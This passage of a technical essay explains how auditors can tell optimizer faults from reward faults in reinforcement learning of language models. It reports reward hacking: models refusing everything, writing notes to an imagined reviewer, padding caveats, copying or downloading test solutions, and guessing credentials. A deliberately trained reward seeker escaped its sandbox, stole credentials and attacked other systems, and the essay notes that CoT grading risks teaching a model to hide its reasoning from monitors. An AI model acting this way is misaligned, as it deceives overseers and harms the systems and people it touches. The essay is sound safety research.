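DPO's loss may be partly responsible for the decline, even though the decline resembles reward hacking. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The data contain two preferences, one for the first answer over the second and one for the second over the first. The loss is lowest when these two answers are equally likely. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them reaches this minimum, but so does one that almost always gives the third answer and gives the other two equally rarely. The data contain no judgement of the third answer, so a mistaken preference cannot explain that policy.

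### Reinforcement learning algorithms with the same flaw

A more direct comparison uses the same flawed reward with three reinforcement learning algorithms. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer safe questions about images and refuse risky ones. In a stress test, one exact refusal phrase earned +5 and every other response earned −1. The best policy under this reward is to refuse everything. A larger model judged how many of the trained models' responses were hacks:

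| Algorithm | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% at all sizes | 48–53% at all sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% at all sizes | 67–68% at all sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% |

Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO resists hacking because dividing by the standard deviation reduces the effect of extreme rewards. In a group of 8 where one answer contains the phrase, that answer has an advantage of 6 under RLOO and 2.6 under GRPO. When half the answers contain it, the advantages are 3.4 and 1. At the same learning rate, RLOO therefore updates the model two to three times as strongly, although optimizers such as Adam can cancel much of the difference. The smallest model also reached a high reward fastest under RLOO and slowest under GRPO.

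If that is the reason, GRPO delays the hack but does not prevent it. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot be the whole explanation, because DAPO also divides by it and did as badly as RLOO on the smallest model.

In separate experiments, changing the reward had a clearer effect. One reward checked only the form of a response and strongly favoured refusals. A second also looked for keywords from a reference answer. Switching to the second reward cut the hacking rate from 42.6 to 25.5 percent in the 2-billion-parameter model and from 18.3 to 11.9 percent in a 32-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning lowered the average quality of both models' responses under the first reward and raised it slightly under the second. More checks did not always help, however, as adding a keyword check for visual evidence increased the smaller model's hacking rate to 27.7 percent.

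Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, found a larger difference between methods. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers, rewarding it only for how close each answer's length was to that of a correct one. If the correct answer is "Red", any three characters earn the highest reward. With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes learned to write short strings of nonsense symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies, used without a penalty, reached a similar reward and did not hack it in any of four runs per setting.

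Qiu and colleagues offer two possible reasons, though they had no direct evidence for either. First, evolution strategies average the reward over many randomly altered copies of the model, so a hack that disappears after a small change in the weights scores poorly. Second, GRPO samples every token at random, which gives it more chances to come across a nonsense symbol.

In Langlois and Everitt's environment, evolution strategies were the only method that learned to deceive the supervisor, so they are not safer in general. Deception earned the highest reward there, whereas in the test of short answers a sensible response could score as well as a hack.

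### What laboratories found when they repaired environments

AI companies have recently traced much of their models' reward hacking to training environments, which include the tasks, their rewards and the software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments where a model can cheat, or can succeed only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had already seen the problem in Claude Sonnet 3.7 (2025), but did not detect that model's tendency to hack rewards until late in training.

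In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added many caveats to its answers to score well on a reward for honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model. In April it stopped all changes to its environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of them, and returned the flagged ones to use only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings.

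*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's language model, describes similar repairs to coding tasks. The model could pass tests by finding a solution left in the files or by downloading one. The developers had a separate agent search for such exploits, fixed the ones it found, and repeated this until it found no more. This reduces the opportunities to hack, but a different model might find exploits that the agent missed.

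The strongest evidence comes from *training a misaligned reward seeker*, in which Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's environments whose rewards they knew could be hacked. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks. In tests without a clear grader or a rewarding way to misbehave, the trained model appeared aligned.

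The comparison shows that training on these environments changed the model's behaviour. Researchers would need to train the same starting model on repaired versions of the 80 environments to learn how much of the change came from the flaws and how much from reinforcement learning in general. Anthropic ran the same simulations on its public models, and none behaved as badly, but those models differ from this one in other ways too.

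Other evidence that repairs work is less direct. Anthropic believes its repairs are a major reason its released models are unlikely to show more dangerous reward seeking, but its August post does not give hacking rates from before and after the repairs. In September, after studying incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems during tests, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had declined in newer models and suggested that updated training environments were responsible.

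### Flaws that a weak optimizer hides

When very different optimizers learn the same hack, the flaw is probably in the reward. Finding no hack is weaker evidence that the reward is sound, because the optimizer may have missed the flaw. If one answer in 10,000 contains a hack, a run that samples 8,000 answers has a 55 percent chance of sampling the hack at least once, while a run that samples 80,000 is almost certain to. Small steps or a strong KL penalty can also keep a hack rare after the model finds it. Singhal and colleagues' changes to PPO slowed the growth in answer length in a similar way.

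A biased optimizer can delay the discovery of a flaw in the reward. In Krueger and colleagues' test, the rewards always favoured cooperation over time, but REINFORCE with γ = 0 did not respond to this incentive, and longer training would not have changed that. The incentive affected behaviour only once selection between learners began. A team that changes its algorithm, trains for longer or starts choosing between runs by score may therefore discover hacks in a reward it has used safely for years.

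## How can an auditor tell an optimizer fault from a reward fault?

The same bad behaviour can come from a faulty optimizer, a faulty reward or both, and a model's outputs rarely show which. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that two reward functions can lead to identical outputs during training and still encourage very different behaviour in new situations. An auditor therefore has to examine the training itself. Quick checks on the code and the reward often identify a likely cause, but measuring how much that cause contributed requires retraining the model without it.

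The main tests, from cheapest to most expensive, need different kinds of access:

| Test | Access needed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Read the loss code | Training code and settings | Where the update departs from the stated formula |
| Run the code on tiny problems | Training code | Which way each departure pushes |
| Compare sampler and trainer probabilities | Logs from both programs, or the weights and both programs | Whether the importance ratios are right |
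| Plot the rewards together | Logs and a separate measure of success | When training went wrong, and a first suspect |
| Score the bad behaviour | The reward function and some outputs | Whether the reward favours the behaviour |
| Retrain with one part changed | All of the above, the data, the starting model and enough computing power | How much each fault contributes |

Someone who sees only a finished model's outputs can measure how often a behaviour occurs and under what conditions, but can't run any of these tests.

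### Reading the loss code

The auditor writes out the gradient of the stated objective and compares it, term by term, with the loss in the code. Most known departures are in one of six places:

| Check | What the exact gradient requires | Likely effect of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Outer discount | A weight of γ^t at step *t* | Late steps count too much |
| Endings and cut-offs | A future value of zero only where the task itself ends | The critic's targets leave out later rewards |
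| Divisors | The same constant for every answer | An answer's length, or the spread of rewards in its group, changes its weight |
| Clipping | No limits on ratios or rewards | Rare actions gain probability slowly, and clipped rewards change the objective |
| KL penalty | K1 in the reward, or a loss with the same gradient | The penalty vanishes, changes form or pushes the wrong way |
| Old probabilities | The sampler's own probabilities | The ratios miss differences between sampler and trainer |

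The auditor also needs the settings of the actual run, because some departures have no effect under some settings. For example, omitting the outer discount changes nothing when γ is 1.

Some divisors are easy to miss. Suppose the stated loss averages over every token in a batch, but the program splits the batch between two processors, averages the loss on each, and then averages the two results. If one processor holds 1,000 tokens and the other 9,000, each token on the first counts nine times as much as each on the second.

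Many teams knowingly accept some bias to reduce noise, so a difference between the code and the formula isn't always a fault. Reading the code doesn't show how large the bias is.

The code that calls the reward function needs checking too. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a bug that, in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, let the reward depend on the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before it answers. A model trained this way may learn to leave out of its reasoning whatever the grader penalizes, which would make the model harder to monitor. This was at least the second such incident at Anthropic.

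OpenAI made a similar mistake with several models. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found it by building an automatic detector for this kind of training and running it on past runs. These were programming errors, but they count as reward faults here because they changed what the score depended on, and even a perfect optimizer would have optimized the altered score.

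### Running the code on tiny problems

An auditor can find a missing term by reading the loss code, then see what its absence does by testing the code on a tiny problem with a known answer. The two-decision environment has only three possible episodes: quitting, continuing without pressing, and continuing and pressing. The auditor can compute the exact average update by passing each episode through the loss code and averaging the three gradients, weighted by the probability of each episode.

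At θ = (0, 0) and γ = 0.9, code that omits the outer discount gives θ₂ an update of 0.125 instead of the correct 0.1125. The auditor would need about 7,500 randomly sampled episodes to reduce the standard error to a fifth of that difference.

The same method works for GRPO. Eight answers that are each right or wrong form only 256 patterns, so a program can go through them all. Suppose the model has a success rate of 0.5 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, and that a sigmoid of a separate parameter sets each rate. If all answers have the same length and the code applies no clipping or penalty, the average updates are:

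| | Medium prompt | Hard prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient of the expected score | 0.250 | 0.0099 | 25 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.219 | 0.0087 | 25 |
| GRPO | 0.464 | 0.0258 | 18 |

The ratios are more informative than the sizes, because a different learning rate could cancel a factor common to both prompts. Dr. GRPO follows the stated objective with slightly smaller steps, while GRPO moves in a different direction. If the auditor doesn't know what the code is supposed to maximize, the symmetry test can at least show whether the code's average update is the gradient of any function.

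A tiny problem can reveal only the faults it triggers. If every answer has the same length, the test can't detect a division by length, and if each batch gets only one update, it can't detect clipping. A useful set of problems therefore includes answers of unequal length, an episode cut short by a time limit, and a second update on the same batch after a probability ratio has passed its clipping limit.

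For methods that learn values, the auditor can compare the learned policy with the best policy. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, did this for a program that teaches students Q-learning on a five-by-five grid. Jueng used value iteration, an exact method for small problems, to find the true values and every best action, and counted any best action as correct because several moves are often equally good. After 50,000 episodes, the program chose a best action in 98.5 percent of states, averaged over 10 random seeds. The exceptions were states the agent rarely visited, so they were not evidence of an error in the code.

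Passing these tests shows that the loss code does the right arithmetic. It doesn't show that the code receives the right data.

### Comparing the sampler and the trainer

In language model training, the most easily overlooked input is the probability that the sampler gave each token. To check it, the auditor takes answers from the run, recomputes each token's probability with the training software and the same weights the sampler used, and compares the results with the sampler's probabilities.

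In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, which built a zero-mismatch reference, Zhong and colleagues compare the sampler and the trainer on an 8-billion-parameter model's solution to a competition problem. The two programs nearly agreed on most of a sentence beginning "The problem states that there exist real numbers". But after "states", the sampler produced "that", while the trainer's most likely next token was a colon followed by line breaks, with a probability of 0.56.

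The auditor should check the largest gaps as well as the average gap at several points in the run, and compute separate averages for tokens with positive and negative advantages.

If both the average and the largest gaps between the sampler and the trainer stay tiny throughout training, the auditor can rule out this mismatch. If the gaps grow, the mismatch may be the cause, but it may also be a symptom of training that was already unstable. The surest way to tell is to rerun the training with a sampler that matches the trainer exactly. An easier way is to rerun it with a correction such as truncated importance weights, but the mismatch may still be the cause even if the correction doesn't help.

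### Plotting the rewards together

The next test compares the written reward with the true return, meaning a more careful measure of what the designers want. This could be expert grading of a sample of answers, or a stricter checker on problems that the model hasn't seen. The two curves suggest where to look first:

| Written reward | True return | First suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | None so far |
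| Rises | Falls or stalls | The reward, or memorized training problems |
| Falls | Falls | The optimizer |
| Flat | Flat | A task the model cannot yet do, or updates that cancel out |

If the written reward keeps falling during training, that suggests an optimizer fault, because small steps along the reward's exact gradient would not keep lowering it. This reasoning fails if the team changed the reward or moved to harder problems during the run.

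On the same plot, the auditor should show how much each update raised the surrogate and how much it raised the written reward on fresh answers. The surrogate's raw value is nearly useless. Under GRPO without a penalty, it is zero at the start of every batch whose answers come from the current policy, because the advantages in each group sum to zero. If the surrogate rises and the written reward doesn't, the optimizer is at fault. Repeating the measurement with far more data per update shows how much of the failure was due to sampling noise. If the surrogate and the written reward both rise while the true return falls, the reward is the likelier cause.

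Luv Verma's *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. For this pattern, the guide recommends looking at each component of the reward separately and checking the model's behavior as well as its accuracy. It also warns against small tests, citing a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500. At 50 percent accuracy, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 questions and 2.2 with 500, so a small test can easily show a decline that never happened.

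A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out an optimizer fault. In Zhong and colleagues' REINFORCE runs, the loss and the gradient's size changed sharply when the reward collapsed. But in the GRPO run that used the sampler's recorded probabilities, the reward fell without comparable spikes in the loss.

### Scoring the bad behaviour

An auditor can test whether the reward favours a behaviour by collecting answers to the same prompts, some with the behaviour and some without, and scoring them all with the written reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that used this comparison. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 percent after the release of GPT-5.1, mostly in odd metaphors, and the habit grew in later models.

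The first clue came from outputs alone. Users could select a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. Per response, the Nerdy personality mentioned them about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers to the same reinforcement learning tasks. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

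This is good evidence of a reward fault, though the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. The auditor could isolate the word's effect by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answer and scoring it again.

The reward applied only to answers with the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI believes that reusing the model's own answers as training examples reinforced the habit. An auditor who tested only the rewards for ordinary conversations could have missed the cause and wrongly blamed the optimizer.

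A behaviour can also earn a high score without being what the reward favours most. Jueng shows this by editing the rewards in the grid. The goal is eight steps from the start and earns 10, each earlier step costs 0.1, and γ is 0.95. A pit four steps away ends the episode and normally costs 10. Jueng tried two positive rewards for the pit:

| Reward for the pit | Value of going to the pit | Value of going to the goal | Runs in which the agent learned to enter the pit |
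|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 10 of 10 |
| 20 | 16.9 | 6.4 | 10 of 10 |

The best policy chooses the pit over the goal only when the pit's reward exceeds 7.77. The agent chose the pit at rewards of both 20 and 5, but for different reasons. At 20, the pit is the best choice, so the reward is at fault. At 5, the goal is still better, but the agent found the pit first, and because the pit ended each episode, the agent rarely got far enough to discover the goal. This is a failure of exploration, and so of the optimizer, though Jueng at first mistook it for reward hacking.

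Nobody can compute the best policy for a large language model, but the auditor can compare the bad answers with the best available alternatives, such as answers written by experts. There are three possible results:

- If the bad answer scores higher than a good one, the reward favours the behaviour.
- If they score the same, the reward leaves the choice open, and the optimizer and the starting model decide.
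- If the bad answer scores lower, the optimizer has probably failed to find or reinforce the better one.

When actions have delayed effects, the comparison must use the reward for the whole episode, because an action that looks bad at the time may lead to a large reward later.

The auditor can also use the reward to score bad behaviour before training starts. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots trained with a reward model that judges images of each attempt. Developers usually trust such a reward if it separates successes from failures and the robot succeeds more often as it trains. A reward can pass both checks while the robot acts on the wrong object more and more often.

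For example, suppose that in ten early attempts the robot barely moves eight times, scoring 0.1 each, picks up the wrong object once for 0.6, and succeeds once for 0.9. The average score is 0.23, so training reinforces picking up the wrong object, which scored above that, as well as succeeding. This happens even though the reward seems to separate failures well from successes, since failures average only 0.16.

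In the experiments, scoring the initial policy's failures predicted where wrong-object failures would grow. Re-rendering each attempt with the objects not mentioned in the instruction back in place, then scoring the new images, removed this growth.

When a reward has several components, the auditor should score the behaviour under the full combination, with the weights used in training. In 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. OpenAI, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting the agreeableness. The main reward could have passed a test on its own even though the combination failed.

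### Retraining with one part changed

The earlier tests can identify faults but not measure their effects. For that, the team must retrain with the optimizer changed and the reward fixed, and then with the reward changed and the optimizer fixed. If both have known faults, it needs four versions. In this invented example, the numbers are the average lengths of wrong answers after training, in tokens:

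| | Flawed reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Biased loss | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Repaired loss | 1,100 | 900 |

Repairing the loss shortens wrong answers by 300 tokens if the reward is still flawed, but by only 100 if someone has already repaired the reward. The main effect of the loss is the average of the two. The main effect of the reward follows in the same way:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{(1400-1100)+(1000-900)}{2}=200,\qquad \text{reward}=\frac{(1400-1000)+(1100-900)}{2}=300$$

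The interaction is the difference between the two effects of repairing the loss:

$$(1400-1100)-(1000-900)=200$$

Compared with the fully repaired version, the biased loss alone adds 100 tokens and the flawed reward alone adds 200, but together they add 500. The extra 200 tokens appear only when both faults are present. This could happen if the flawed reward led the model to write more long wrong answers and the biased loss then penalized those answers too lightly.

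The optimizer's percentage share of the fault therefore has no single value, because it depends on which fault is repaired first. Repairing the loss first removes 300 of the 500 extra tokens, or 60 percent. Repairing it after the reward removes 100, or 20 percent. The main effect is the average of the two, 200 tokens or 40 percent, but averaging assigns half of the interaction to each fault only by convention.

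If the team has time for only one repair, it should repair the reward, which would remove 400 tokens, rather than the loss, which would remove 300. If the reward is a model of human preferences that nobody knows how to fix, the team can still remove 300 tokens by repairing the loss.

Experiments that change only one part and take fewer resources include best-of-*n* sampling, training with random rewards, and small unit tests for incentives a learner should ignore.

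### Random seeds

Each of the four averages needs several training runs. If average length has a standard deviation of σ across random seeds and the team trains *n* runs of each version, the standard error is σ/√*n* for a main effect and 2σ/√*n* for the interaction. With σ = 100 and four runs of each version, the standard errors are 50 and 100 tokens. The loss effect of 200 is four standard errors from zero, but the interaction, also 200, is only two. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 50 tokens would take 16 runs of each version, or 64 in total.

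A standard deviation of 100 may be too low, since average lengths in the GRPO seed comparison described earlier ranged from 652 to 2,264 tokens. If it were 500, the team would need 100 runs of each version to measure a main effect with a standard error of 50 tokens.

Pairing the runs can reduce this noise. In the experiments where Mao and colleagues trained two models on the same answers and coin flips, they also started each pair of runs with the same values for the added trainable parameters. In ordinary training, paired runs can share a starting model and prompt order, but the models soon generate different answers, so pairing helps less.

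### Tuning after each change

A change to the loss usually changes both the size and the direction of the updates. Replacing GRPO with Dr. GRPO at group size 8 makes the average update two to three times smaller, so less reward hacking could mean that the model learned less. The team can check this by comparing the two versions when they reach the same written reward, as well as after the same number of steps.

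It should also compare the versions after tuning each one's settings separately, because an algorithm that fails with one set of settings can do well with another, as PPO without clipping did. The comparison with fixed settings shows what would have happened if the team had changed one line of code in the original run, while the tuned comparison shows how well each algorithm can work.

Tuning can introduce bias. If the team picks the settings with the highest written reward, it may pick those that best exploit a flaw. The team can reduce this risk by choosing the selection rule and the number of trials in advance, and using the same ones for all four versions.

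### Do small reruns carry over to large models?

Few teams can afford to retrain a large model dozens of times, but a small model used in its place may respond differently. In the refusal stress test, for example, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO hacked the reward much less often than the 2-billion-parameter one. Mixture-of-experts models can also have much larger gaps between sampler and trainer than dense models.

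Even models with the same size and starting score can improve by very different amounts in training. Mao and colleagues compared two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that both scored 3.5 percent on arithmetic problems. With the same rewards for correct answers, one version's best run reached 8.5 percent and the other's reached 55 percent.

Short reruns can also miss slow faults. Zhong and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model improved for 280 steps before it started to decline, so a 100-step rerun would have made the mismatch look harmless.

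A better compromise is to save copies of the large model throughout training, go back to one from before the behaviour appeared, and continue training from there separately with each change. This keeps the size and the starting model the same and takes a fraction of the compute. It can't undo what the model learned before that point, so if the behaviour still appears, the changed part may still be the cause.

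When a fault affects only a few episodes, both the number and the share of affected episodes matter. OpenAI investigated its grading mistake partly by training models with graders that could see the models' reasoning. Redwood Research notes that all but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model did. It found this evidence compelling for the properties of reasoning that OpenAI measured, but warned that other properties might change after less training.

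### What companies disclose

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, describe behaviour in detail but give little detail about the optimizer. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but names no algorithm, loss or settings. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers only to "post-training and fine-tuning". *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training methods of the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed.

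European law requires another public document with a different purpose. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the types and quantities of training data.

Companies are more open about faulty rewards. Anthropic reports that some of Mythos 5.1's computer-use training environments had inadvertently rewarded it for guessing login credentials. Related reward hacking then appeared in environments outside the training set. Anthropic checked every computer-use environment in the training mix and removed the affected ones from later runs.

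The company post-mortems described here cover goblins, excessive agreeableness, credential guessing and graders that could see the reasoning, and all of them trace the problem to the reward. Researchers who could read or run the code found most of the known optimizer faults, such as the division by length in open-source PPO programs. The difference may reflect what outsiders can inspect, so it isn't evidence that optimizer faults are rare in commercial models.

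Redwood Research's review shows how much an outside auditor can learn when a company cooperates. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings and added answers to the reviewers' most important questions. OpenAI gave two main arguments that the grading mistake did little harm. The graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and a measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

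The reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern about the mistake. Part of the remaining doubt was about small effects. Graders that could not see the reasoning might disagree 3 percent of the time just because their prompts differed slightly, which would hide a 1 percent effect of seeing the reasoning.

A weak effect could still matter if training was long enough. The affected grader was used in 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. If the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1 percent of those, and received a lower score only when it did, the penalty would apply to 15 of every million training episodes. To judge whether that could teach the model to hide the goal, an auditor would need to know the total amount of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI withheld as commercially sensitive.

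The conclusion therefore depends on how much the auditor trusts the company. The reviewer found OpenAI's case very reasonable assuming the missing information supported it, somewhat weaker on the published evidence alone, and "absolutely not convincing" assuming OpenAI had selected its evidence to persuade.

As a different kind of check on its system card, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of the alignment section. The model judged the draft accurate but pointed out some omissions, including two observations that Anthropic said it needed other parties' permission to describe. The review compared the draft with what staff had discussed, so it could not reveal a fault in the loss that nobody had noticed.

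With only a system card and access to the finished model, an outside auditor can confirm that a behaviour exists and check whether the company's explanation fits the pattern of outputs. These checks can't rule out an optimizer fault or show how much the optimizer and the reward each contributed. But a company could allow stronger tests without releasing its code or weights. It could run the auditor's tiny problems through its loss code and return the average updates, or score pairs of answers that the auditor supplies and report which answer in each pair gets the higher reward.
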